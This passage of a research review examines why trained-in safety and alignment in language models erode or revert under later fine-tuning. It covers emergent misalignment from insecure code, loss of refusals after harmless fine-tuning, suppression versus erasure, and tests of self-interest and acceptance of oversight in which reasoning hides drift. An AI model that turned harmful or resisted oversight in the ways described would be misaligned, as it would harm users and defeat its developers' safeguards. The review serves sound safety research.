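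The derivation assumes that the model can give only two answers and that each pair trains in isolation. In a real model, the margin can rise while the preferred answer becomes less likely, if the other answer's probability falls even more and a third answer becomes more likely. The model's behaviour can therefore still change when the margin is constant.

Xu and colleagues tested the formula by flipping some of the labels used to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The measured margins were several times too large, so they replaced β with a smaller value fitted to the run without flipped labels:

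| Labels flipped | Formula with β = 0.1 | Formula with fitted β | Measured final margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit | 1,041 |
| 5% | 29 | 130 | 114 |
| 10% | 22 | 97 | 97 |
| 20% | 14 | 61 | 64 |

One fitted number thus accounts for three measurements fairly well. The formula did worse for label smoothing on a variant of the loss that has no reference model. More smoothing gave smaller margins, as predicted, but they were 21 to 36 times the formula's values, a range too wide for any single correction factor to fit. Margins recorded at the end of a run may also still have been changing.

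Giving the training dynamics an attractor does not necessarily improve the model. For example, adding label smoothing to ordinary DPO lowered scores on an instruction-following test by about one point on average across three models.

The equations also imply that a large margin takes much longer to build than to lose. At β = 0.1 without smoothing, raising the margin from 0 to 50 takes about 15,200 units of time. If a later stage used the same loss with the preferences reversed, the margin would return to 0 in about 600. This is because the original loss is almost flat at large positive margins, where the reversed loss is steep. The earlier stage's attractor would not keep the margin from falling, because it belongs to that stage's training map and not the later one's.

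### Elasticity and data compression

Further fine-tuning often seems to return aligned models to their earlier behaviour. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this elasticity and explain it in terms of data compression. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it into fewer bits. Training on several datasets therefore amounts to compressing all of them with one code of limited size, and such a code compresses the largest dataset best.

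Suppose that the pretraining, alignment and later fine-tuning datasets have sizes N₁, N₂ and N₃, each much larger than the next. If c₁ and c₂ measure how well the model compresses the first two, the theorem is

dc₂/dN₃ ≈ C × (N₁/N₂) × dc₁/dN₃

where C is a constant. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, new data affect the compression of the alignment data on the order of 10,000 times as much. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

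The proof assumes that the probabilities of texts in each dataset follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation. A more serious problem is that the model in the theorem trains on all three datasets pooled. Suppose the pretraining data contain 1,000 times as many replies to harmful requests as the alignment data, and 10% of the pretraining replies are refusals. Even if every reply in the alignment data is a refusal, a model that matches the pool refuses only 10.1% of the time. Real models refuse far more often because they train on the alignment data last. The theorem leaves out the order of training, which is essential to any account of reversion.

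The direction of the change is also unclear. Ji and colleagues define their measure as a constant minus the compressed length. An increase should therefore mean better compression, but they interpret it as damage. The theorem at most supports a claim about relative size, and the evidence for reversion has to come from experiments.

Ji and colleagues tested whether models resist alignment. They saved three checkpoints while fine-tuning a pretrained model and collected each checkpoint's answers to new prompts. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later checkpoints' answers, and later checkpoints on earlier checkpoints' answers. Training on the earlier checkpoint's answers gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although the smallest gap was between 0.1719 and 0.1721. The two directions use different target texts, so the loss may be lower because an earlier checkpoint's answers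 are easier to predict.

In their other main experiment, Ji and colleagues tested reversion by fine-tuning Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more examples in the first stage began the second with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The decline later slowed, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models nearing their pretrained behaviour.

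The initial fall was faster and the later decline slower in larger models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in checkpoints with more pretraining (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). This fits a stronger pull towards pretraining, but larger and longer-trained models may simply learn faster from any new data. Ji and colleagues saw the same pattern when they reversed the order, with negative reviews first and positive ones second, but faster learning would also explain that result.

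*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence by measuring how far fine-tuned models were from both their pretrained and their aligned versions. The team fine-tuned two aligned models on harmless instructions, comparing examples that produced large gradients with examples that produced moderate ones. The large-gradient examples left Qwen-2.5-7B closer to its pretrained version (a divergence of 0.14, against 0.18 for the moderate-gradient examples) and further from its aligned version (0.25 against 0.17). A Llama model showed the same pattern, and both models became less safe.

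This matches elasticity's prediction more directly than a falling safety score does. But most of the large-gradient examples were tasks with short answers, and aligned models tend to respond to such tasks at length, so part of the movement may have been a change of style. When Bach and colleagues checked whether these examples' gradients pointed back towards the pretrained weights, they found only modest correlations in the last layer (0.18 to 0.41) and none in the middle layers.

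### Rebound and driving forces

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive the change in alignment from the update itself. Their simplest case has one prompt and a fixed list of possible answers, each of which is either aligned or not. Let S be the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. Let π₊ be its distribution over answers when it gives an aligned one, and π₋ its distribution when it doesn't. The full distribution is then

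π = Sπ₊ + (1 − S)π₋

Each answer has its own logit. If the training data have distribution p, a step of supervised fine-tuning changes the logits by η(p − π), where η is the learning rate. This assumes that training on one answer affects no other answer's logit directly, which is what theorists call an identity kernel. The gradient of S with respect to the logits is S(1 − S)(π₊ − π₋), so

ΔS ≈ ηS(1 − S)(π₊ − π₋) · (p − π)

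where the dot means multiplying the entries for each answer and adding up the products. No answer is both aligned and unaligned, so π₊ · π₋ is zero, and substituting for π gives

ΔS ≈ ηS(1 − S)[(π₊ − π₋) · p − S‖π₊‖² + (1 − S)‖π₋‖²]

Huang and colleagues call the term containing p the driving force and the other two terms together the rebound force. When there is one aligned answer and one unaligned answer, and all the data is aligned, the equation reduces to the earlier one for training the two-action policy on supervised examples, apart from a factor of 2.

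‖π₊‖² measures how narrow the aligned answers are. It is 1 if the model always refuses in the same words and 0.1 if it is equally likely to use any of ten refusals. Suppose the model refuses 90% of the time and has ten equally likely harmful answers. The rebound force is −0.89 with one possible refusal and −0.08 with ten, so the equation predicts that varied refusals make alignment more stable.

Despite its name, the rebound force can't move a model without new data. If a model trains on its own outputs, p equals π, the two forces cancel exactly, and the average change in S is zero. The same holds in the general theorem, which uses the full neural tangent kernel, because the kernel multiplies p and π alike. Individual batches still move S at random, as in the repeated Gaussian estimates. The rebound force is therefore part of the difference between the data and the model rather than a restoring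 force.

The general theorem assumes that the kernel's relative structure stays stable during fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues restrict the theorem to supervised fine-tuning on limited data and say its validity at industrial scale is unclear. They can't measure either force in a large model, so their experiments test only the theorem's qualitative predictions.

To test the effect of narrowness, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to deliberately varied styles. They then fine-tuned the models on unsafe answers or on ordinary instructions. Among models with the same safety score, those trained on narrower answers lost safety faster, even when fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. This supports the prediction, but the narrower sets also produced less safe models before this fine-tuning, so those sets may have taught a shallower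 habit in ways the equation doesn't describe.

### Faster learning the second time

The equation also predicts that two models with the same score can learn at different speeds. Suppose both give aligned answers 10% of the time, and the training data always contain one particular refusal. One model spreads its aligned answers equally over ten refusals. The other, because of earlier training, gives the refusal in the data for half of its aligned answers. If both have ten equally likely unaligned answers, the equation predicts that the second model will initially improve about three times as much per step.

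Huang and colleagues call this rehearsal priming and tested it in three stages. They trained models on one behaviour, reversed it with opposite data, and then returned to the original data. Models with longer first stages would normally enter the third stage with different scores, so the researchers started that stage from checkpoints that all scored close to the original baseline.

Models with a longer first stage learned faster in the third, whether the behaviour was giving safe answers, writing positive film reviews or writing negative ones. The same happened with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples produces broadly harmful behaviour. A few steps on benign data largely removed the misalignment, but it returned after a few steps on the bad examples.

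This experiment is the most informative on any of these theories because it matches the scores, and so shows that the score doesn't capture the system's whole state. It doesn't establish that the trace lies in π₊ and π₋, as the theory proposes. Linear models of forgetting produce a similar head start, since training on a second task doesn't necessarily undo every change the first made to the weights. Wherever the trace lies, a behavioural test can't distinguish a model that never learned a harmful habit from one that learned it and can quickly relearn it.

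### Why a harmless direction can bend

Fine-tuning on harmless data often makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. This is surprising because, in a model with billions of weights, a random update almost certainly has almost no component along any small set of directions that matter for safety. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose that fine-tuning starts in a harmless direction and then curves toward the directions that matter for safety.

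Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the aligned weights and H its Hessian there. Under gradient flow, the weights after a short time t have moved by

−tg + ½t²Hg + smaller terms

Even if the fine-tuning gradient g has no component along the directions to which alignment is sensitive, Hg can have one, where H is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. The weights then drift in these directions in proportion to t², where t is the training time. If alignment was at its best before fine-tuning, the damage is proportional to the square of the drift. The damage therefore grows as t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

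An example with two weights, a and b, is enough to show this. Both start at zero, the fine-tuning loss is −a + ab, and the loss of alignment is 50b². At first the gradient changes only a, which has no effect on alignment. But as a grows, the term ab pushes b away from zero, so that b ≈ −t²/2 at time t. The loss of alignment is about 0.00125 at time 0.1, 0.02 at time 0.2 and 0.32 at time 0.4.

The theorem needs three conditions, which Springer and colleagues call the Alignment Instability Condition:

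- Alignment depends mainly on a few sharply curved directions.
- The initial gradient almost misses these directions.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path into them.

Springer and colleagues conclude that damage is inevitable under these conditions, but the third condition already assumes that training bends toward the sensitive directions. The result also holds only early in training. If the initial gradient has a small component ε along the sensitive directions and the bending has strength γ, the lower bound on the drift is γt²/2 − εt, which is positive only after t exceeds 2ε/γ. Adam complicates the analysis because its rescaling can make the first step move along directions in which the gradient has no component.

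Their experiments support the first condition. They estimated the Fisher information matrix on 100 safe answers. This matrix measures how strongly small changes in the weights alter a model's predictions, and a few directions dominated it. They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and measured how much each change in the weights overlapped with these directions. When they trained all the weights, the overlap was generally larger for the datasets that did more harm, with one exception. When they used LoRA, they found no clear relation between overlap and harm.

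These tests don't check the t⁴ law. The overlap is calculated from the total weight change from fine-tuning, which would be the same whether the path bent toward the sensitive directions or headed for them from the start. A direct test would measure the loss of alignment at many early steps. On logarithmic axes, a bending path would give a line of slope 4, and a path that started with a substantial overlap would give a slope of 2. Springer and colleagues consider the bending term itself too computationally demanding to calculate for large models.

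### A disrupted route to the output

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses Fisher information but gives a different explanation. In this account, an aligned model recognizes harmful requests in its earlier layers, and its last layers turn this recognition into a refusal. Fine-tuning on harmless data disrupts the last step but leaves most of the recognition intact.

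In one study, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the share of harmful requests that models answered from nearly zero to as much as 85.7%. Examples whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety did about as much damage as examples with little conflict or examples chosen at random. This counts against the idea that a few unusual examples cause the harm.

Alignment had made the models' safety curvature about a hundred times smaller in most layers. The harmless fine-tuning reduced it further in the middle layers but raised it 11.2-fold in part of the last layer. In a comparison using science questions, the rise was only 1.2-fold. To follow the refusal signal, Guo and colleagues decoded the internal state after each layer as if it were the final state. Refusal words still became more likely through the later layers, but the probability of compliance words rose earlier and ended higher.

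Copying internal states between the aligned and fine-tuned models showed that the last layer had the largest effect on whether the model refused. This is partly automatic, because hardly any computation follows the last layer and its state carries nearly everything that earlier layers contributed. The ease of restoring safe behavior is better evidence that the fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests. A few safety examples restored refusals, and starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved the share of harmful answers without changing any weights.

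The two curvature theories seem to conflict, since Springer and colleagues locate alignment in sharply curved directions, while Guo and colleagues find that alignment flattens the curvature. Both can hold if the curvature is small overall but concentrated in a few directions. The flattening may also be a by-product of the model's confidence. Guo and colleagues compute curvature from the gradient of a correct refusal's log-probability, and this gradient shrinks as the refusal becomes more certain. In a model with two answers, the squared gradient is 2,500 times smaller at a refusal probability of 99% than at 50%. Rising curvature could therefore result from lost safety rather than cause it, although this wouldn't explain why curvature rises only in the last layers.

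### Whether deeper alignment reverts faster

The theories conflict most directly over the effect of more alignment training. Ji and colleagues found that it made the later reversal faster and left the model with a worse score. Huang and colleagues found that the model quickly returned to the baseline regardless of how long alignment training had lasted.

Part of the conflict depends on what "faster" means. Suppose that a model always refuses in the same words, that its unaligned answers vary widely and that the driving force is zero. Under Huang and colleagues' equation, the refusal rate S then falls at a speed proportional to S²(1 − S), which is 0.081 at a refusal rate of 90% but only 0.0098 at 99%. Measured in log-odds, ln(S/(1 − S)), the speed is proportional to S, so it is slightly higher at 99%. The more strongly aligned model still takes longer to reach any given refusal rate because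 it has further to fall. The margin equation for preference training behaves the same way.

No such one-variable equation can reproduce Ji and colleagues' result. If the score alone determined how fast it fell on given data, a model starting at 99% would have to pass through 90% and then follow the same path as a model that started there, so it could never finish below that model. The equation therefore needs a second variable, such as the narrowness of the aligned answers, which longer training on the same examples might increase. Rehearsal priming independently shows that the score alone is not enough.

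The two studies differed in method as well as results. Ji and colleagues varied the number of alignment examples, while Huang and colleagues varied the number of training steps, so their deeper models probably also differed in the variety of their answers. An experiment that varied depth and variety separately in the same model could show which speeds up the reversal.

The theories also differ on what remains after the reversal. In the elasticity account, the model reverts towards its pretrained behaviour, which does not by itself explain why models with the same score would relearn at different speeds. Rehearsal priming and the surviving refusal signal suggest that much of the earlier training remains in the weights after the behaviour disappears.

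## Experiments that reverse and repeat fine-tuning

A model can retain traces of earlier training even after its safety score is restored. To detect them, researchers who change a model's behaviour and then change it back also train the model again or examine its internal states. Many of these experiments use emergent misalignment because it lets researchers change behaviour broadly with a few thousand narrow examples.

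### How emergent misalignment develops

Jan Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned aligned models on coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

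Later that year, Edward Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect with a LoRA correction of rank 1, the lowest possible rank, which makes the training path easier to follow. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes the Turner group's result as a sharp transition between an aligned and a misaligned regime. The weights could have crossed into another basin of attraction, but behaviour can also change suddenly while the weights move smoothly, for example if a model always gives its most likely answer and the probability of a harmful answer gradually rises above that of a safe one.

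The same group also compared two ways in which a model can learn to give bad advice. A model that learns the narrow solution gives bad advice only in the training domain, while one that learns the general solution is harmful in other domains too. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, report that models can learn the narrow solution, but that the general one has a lower loss and is more robust to perturbations. The lower loss helps explain why ordinary fine-tuning favours the general solution. Robustness does not by itself make that solution an attractor. If it means that the loss is nearly flat around the solution, training pushes displaced weights back only weakly.

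A reader of an Alignment Forum post about this research, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, asked whether a low-loss path connects the narrow and general solutions or a high barrier separates them. If there is a barrier, a model at the narrow solution might stay there through further training on the same data, but if a path leads steadily downhill, the model would probably drift into general misalignment.

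In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested how common emergent misalignment is. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 coding examples, using insecure code for one version of each model and secure code for another. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times each, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. Schreiber and Goldstein counted only the difference between the two versions as emergent misalignment, because any fine-tuning can weaken alignment a little.

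Schreiber and Goldstein ran the experiment with two random seeds. Of the 12 models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly misaligned with both seeds. Three did so with one seed, and seven with neither. Both of the consistent models have more than 200 billion parameters, so size seems to matter, but it can't be a strict requirement, since Betley and colleagues saw a strong effect in a model with 32 billion. The training data matter too. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned, although this test was less demanding because the advice and many of the sentence openings concerned harm and safety.

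Misalignment from insecure code appeared after the models had learned most of the coding task. For each of the seven runs that showed the effect, Schreiber and Goldstein found the last checkpoint at which the insecure and secure versions did not yet differ significantly. By then, the models had learned 93% of the task on average. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had reached 93% by step 8 of 40, and its alignment deteriorated sharply afterwards. With medical advice, misalignment appeared when the models had learned only 39% of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment from insecure code results from overtraining and that developers can usually avoid it by stopping early.

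A model whose training is stopped early may still have changed. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as badly as the version trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained version. The tendency was apparently present in Qwen3-235B before the ordinary test could detect it.

Misalignment that appears late may also develop as part of learning the task, rather than as something separate that the model learns afterwards. A coding test can't measure much further progress once a model nears the top score, but the training loss can keep falling. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that in most cases misalignment increased roughly logarithmically as the training loss fell.

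They also searched for a solution that fits the bad data equally well without broad misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised the rate, which could move the weights from one basin to another. They looked for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower training loss was also better aligned, and recorded the largest gap in alignment. The gap shrank as they enlarged the test, so sampling noise probably accounted for much of it.

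Zhang and colleagues point out that the runs may have reached the same minimum or several minima that all produce misalignment. Their result is compatible with the narrow solution of Soligo et al., which has a higher loss and so would not have met Zhang and colleagues' criterion. The result covers only one model and one dataset.

Different datasets seem to lead to different misaligned states, which the same behavioural test would not distinguish. If general misalignment were a single attractor, models that reach it from different data should end up in similar internal states. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted from each misaligned model a direction of internal activity associated with its misalignment. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77 (1 would mean identical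 directions), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more harmful.

### Alternating bad and good advice

The most direct test of reversal is to train a model alternately on opposite data. In a linear model, this makes the weights move back and forth forever.

Rao and colleagues reversed and repeated fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. They trained the model on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again (bad–good–bad), and in a separate order that began and ended with safe answers (good–bad–good). For each order, they used two kinds of LoRA, a single rank-1 correction and a set of rank-32 corrections throughout the model.

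At intervals during training, the model answered eight harmless questions 50 times each, and GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Rao and colleagues also tried a standard test of harmful requests but saw no strong signal, so a model can start giving harmful answers to harmless questions while its responses to harmful requests hardly change.

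The first results seemed to show a rapid and lasting recovery. In the bad–good–bad order, misalignment rose sharply in the first risky phase, fell to a low level within the first five steps (40 examples) of safe training, and stayed low even when the model trained on risky answers again. In the good–bad–good order, misalignment also rose in the risky phase, but with larger fluctuations.

Fine-tuning on the same risky answers misaligned the original model but not the realigned one, as if realignment had made it resistant. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence that a model's training history affects how it responds to further fine-tuning.

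But the apparent resistance was largely an effect of answer length, because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the realigned model became misaligned again in the second risky phase, and most of the rapid realignment disappeared. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

Rao and colleagues do not establish why length had this effect. Longer answers contain more tokens, so the safe phase may have trained the model more than the risky phases did. The model may also have learned a long, careful style that GPT-4o-mini tended to rate as aligned. Measuring misalignment on answers of equal length would help distinguish these explanations.

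The format of the training data also matters. Li and colleagues changed the format of training examples while keeping their content, for instance by turning a question about favourite music into a request for a function that returns the answer. This alone cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. A fair cycle therefore needs good and bad answers that match in length and format and differ only in the quality of the advice.

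The choice of test questions can also distort the result. Li and colleagues measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training data in the original model's internal representations. After fine-tuning, the models gave less harmful answers to prompts further from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. With only eight questions, a reversal can look more or less complete depending on which questions the test includes.

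Rao and colleagues also looked for the sharp transition in the weights. At each step, they computed the cosine between two vectors that start at the current weights, one ending at the weights five steps earlier and the other at the weights five steps later. The cosine is −1 if the path is straight, +1 if it doubles back on itself, and near 0 for a random walk in many dimensions.

In the first risky phase, the cosine for the rank-1 correction spiked around step 200, but misalignment did not change then. In later phases the cosine rose and fell many times, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, and these oscillations grew larger from phase to phase. A sudden turn in the weights is therefore not a reliable sign of misalignment, though Turner and colleagues may still be right about their own runs.

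### Telling suppression, erasure and hysteresis apart

Fine-tuning suppresses a behaviour if the model stops showing it but keeps the internal representations that supported it. It erases the behaviour if those representations disappear too. Three kinds of test give these results:

| Test | After suppression | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | Behaviour absent | Behaviour absent |
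| Examining internal states | Supporting representations present | Supporting representations absent |
| Retraining on the original data | Usually faster than in a model that never learned the behaviour | No faster than in such a model |

In physics, a system shows hysteresis if its response depends on its past as well as its present condition. To test for hysteresis in models, researchers give the same further training to two models that behave alike but have different training histories. The models show hysteresis if they respond differently because of those histories. A suppressed behaviour usually causes hysteresis because the model can relearn it quickly, but other hidden differences between the models can also cause it.

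The cycles of good and bad advice come close to such a test. The bad–good–bad and good–bad–good orders both include a risky phase that follows a safe one, but only in the first has the model already trained on risky answers by then. If the phase lengths were matched and the two models had equal scores at the start of these risky phases, a faster rise in misalignment in the model with earlier risky training would be evidence of a hidden trace. Rao and colleagues did not compare how fast misalignment rose in the two cases. They showed that misalignment can return, which is consistent with both complete reversal and the faster relearning seen in rehearsal priming.

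### Fast suppression and slow erasure

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured suppression and erasure separately. They invented a grammar that generates each sequence of 16 tokens from a single symbol through four levels of branching. At each level, a symbol can expand into any of six pairs of lower-level symbols, which act as synonyms. They trained a Transformer with 12.6 million parameters on the full grammar, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six expansions for each symbol. The new data omitted the other three expansions but did not contradict them.

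Before fine-tuning, the model used the soon-to-disappear expansions half of the time. This share soon fell to nearly zero, starting at the lowest level. The drop at level ℓ took time roughly proportional to 3^(ℓ/2), so the top level took about five times as long as the lowest.

Luo and colleagues replaced part of an input with a deleted synonym and compared the model's internal states before and after the swap. The two sets of states stayed almost identical long after the model had stopped producing deleted expansions. The model could also still interpret deleted expansions in its input well enough to predict what should follow. Both abilities faded only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

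Prompting did not bring the behaviour back. When Luo and colleagues gave the model the first half of a sequence containing deleted expansions, it usually interpreted those expansions correctly but completed the sequence with permitted ones. Failing to elicit a behaviour with prompts is therefore not evidence that fine-tuning has erased it.

They attribute the slow erasure to noise in the updates. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step, so after t steps a weight has moved about ηt if the steps keep the same direction, and about η√t if their directions are random. At a learning rate of 0.0001, moving a weight by 0.01 takes 100 steps in a constant direction but about 10,000 in random directions. At a tenth of that learning rate, it takes 1,000 steps in a constant direction and about a million in random directions.

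The measurements at three learning rates (η) fit this account. The time to suppression was proportional to 1/η, and the time to erasure was proportional to 1/η². A lower learning rate therefore lengthens the period in which a behaviour is absent but easy to recover.

In another test, Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The share of deleted expansions then levelled off at a small value, but the internal representations faded just as before, so continued suppression did not cause the fading.

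This resembles drift along neutral directions. The fine-tuning data neither damage nor maintain the representations of deleted expansions, so random movements accumulate. Strong weight decay made the representations fade sooner. A strong enough penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights preserved the representations for the whole run, but the behaviour disappeared as quickly as without the penalty. If a developer used such a penalty to protect a trained-in value, the model might likewise still be able to recognize harmful requests but stop refusing them.

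Retraining on the full grammar gave a less clear result. Models taken between suppression and erasure relearned the deleted expansions at the upper three levels faster than an untrained network learned them. After the longest fine-tuning, relearning was faster only at the top level. However, relearning had begun to slow while the representations were still intact, because continued fine-tuning kept making the deleted expansions less probable. Slow relearning alone is therefore weak evidence of erasure. The comparison also used only one random seed.

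Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with natural language. They pretrained a model with 34 million parameters on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model largely stopped writing French long before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated only after about that point. When bilingual training resumed from step 100, French recovered almost immediately. When it resumed from step 1,000 or later, recovery took nearly as long as learning French did for a model that had seen only English. An English–Turkish model behaved similarly.

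The evidence from larger models is weaker. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to use a single code formatting style, and saw the two timescales only in some cases.

The timing of erasure matters to anyone who hopes to restore a model's values after unwanted fine-tuning. In the bilingual model, 100 steps covered about 3.3 million tokens at a learning rate of 0.00006. If the 1/η² rule also holds for this model, the same deterioration would take 36 times as many steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. Luo and colleagues did not measure how long refusals or other values take to erase, and those times could be very different. Fine-tuning on harmful answers also directly trains the model not to refuse, whereas their data only omitted French.

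### Same behaviour, different response

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested for hysteresis with models that had never lost or regained a behaviour. They made six copies of an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint that had been pretrained on 49 billion tokens. They then continued pretraining each copy on 500 million tokens from a different source, about 1% of the amount used to train the checkpoint. The sources were safety text (harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts), two collections of web text, writing about norms for AI, mathematical text and synthetic educational text.

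All six copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals. Afterwards, their scores on refusals, instruction following and general capability were within about one percentage point of each other.

Lu and colleagues then trained the copies further with DPO, using preference data that did not target safety. In a separate experiment, they used reinforcement learning to teach two of the copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both kinds of training reduced refusals of harmful requests, but the copy that had seen safety text lost fewer:

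| Further training and refusal test | Fall in refusal rate, web-text copy | Fall in refusal rate, safety-text copy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, AdvBench | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| DPO, BeaverTails | 33.0 points | 27.8 points |
| DPO, XSTest | 51.9 points | 35.7 points |
| DPO, average of the three tests | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |
| Reinforcement learning, average of the three tests | 16.9 points | 6.1 points |

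The two copies learned the arithmetic task about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy, so differences in learning can't explain the gap. The safety-text copy also didn't start with more refusals. Copying refusal phrases is an unlikely explanation, because the text about norms for AI contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text but gave no consistent protection.

The order of the data made a large difference. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies of the model on the same web text and safety text, in opposite orders. On XSTest, the copy trained on the safety text last lost 34.8 points under DPO, while the copy trained on it first lost 50.7. The other tests showed the same pattern. Web text that came after the safety text had thus largely removed its hidden protective effect before supervised fine-tuning began, which makes this a short-lived form of hysteresis.

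The effect also shrank as the safety text became a smaller share of pretraining. The advantage over web text was 9.1 points when the extra 500 million tokens came after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, 3.0 points after 504 billion and about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. The 3.0-point figure is uncertain because its standard deviation across seeds was 4.5 points. In copies of the model made after 49 billion tokens, 50 million tokens of safety text still had a clear effect, but 5 million had almost none. If the effect depends on the share, a model with 4 trillion tokens of pretraining would need at least several billion tokens of safety text for a comparable effect.

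The safety text protected a general tendency to refuse. The safety-text copy also refused harmless requests more often, and a separate classifier measured at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' outputs were. These results don't establish that the copy had kept better values.

A simpler explanation is also possible, because models with matching refusal rates can still assign different probabilities to refusing. Suppose two models always give their most likely answer and both refuse a certain request, but refusal leads compliance by 1 unit of log-probability in one model and by 5 in the other. If further training reduces both leads by 2, only the model with the smaller lead starts to comply. Comparing the probabilities before the last stage would show whether the copies differed in this way or only in how their weights responded to training.

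Lu and colleagues' comparison is good evidence of hysteresis in small models, but it does not locate the trace or show whether a lost refusal is suppressed or erased. Researchers could apply the tests that Luo and colleagues used for French to the copies that lost most of their refusals. They would check whether the copies' internal states still differ between harmful and harmless requests, and whether the copies relearn to refuse faster than a model that never refused learns to.

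## Whether trained-in values survive later training stages

Developers rarely intend later training stages to reverse a model's values. After teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, they usually train it on code, chemistry or general conversation, and any loss of refusals is a side effect. To measure this, researchers instil a value at one stage, put the model through another, and test the value again. The result depends heavily on the later data, and some of the reported changes are small enough to be noise.

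### How large a change a test can detect

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) set out to establish the precision of a behavioural test before relying on its results. He wrote 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would decline resources that its task doesn't need, and 30 about accepting human oversight, each in six wordings. He also used 35 harmful requests from a standard test. Two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, answered everything twice, and a larger model labelled the answers.

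Two sets of answers from an unchanged model should differ only by chance. On the self-interest questions they typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Most of this noise came from randomness in the model's answers and little from the labelling, so more questions would improve precision more than a better labeller would.

Kaplan defines the smallest detectable drift as the change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. On self-interest, it was about 3 points when nearly all of a model's answers were aligned and 6.5 to 11 points when they were more mixed. On the harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions. Asking the same questions again helps much less, because answers to the same question tend to be similar.

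The measured effect of training on harmful advice also depends on the baseline. Even fine-tuning on correct medical advice lowered refusals of harmful requests, by 19 points in Llama and by 31 points in Qwen when Qwen answered without reasoning first. Like Schreiber and Goldstein, Kaplan therefore compared models trained on harmful advice with models trained on correct answers to the same questions, rather than with the original models.

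Reasoning before answering hid much of the drift. After fine-tuning on data in which 75% of the medical answers were harmful, Qwen gave aligned answers to the self-interest questions 30 points less often than the reference with reasoning off, but only 1 point less often with reasoning on. About 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change. The fine-tuning examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers directly. Kaplan also suggests that reasoning may allow the original safety training to influence the answer again. Under either explanation, a model that passes with reasoning on can fail when an operator turns reasoning off to save money.

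### Values instilled in pretraining

On the elasticity account, models tend to revert towards their pretrained behaviour, so values instilled in pretraining should last longest. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added texts about well-behaved AI systems to a model's pretraining data. After identical post-training, this model gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model without the added texts.

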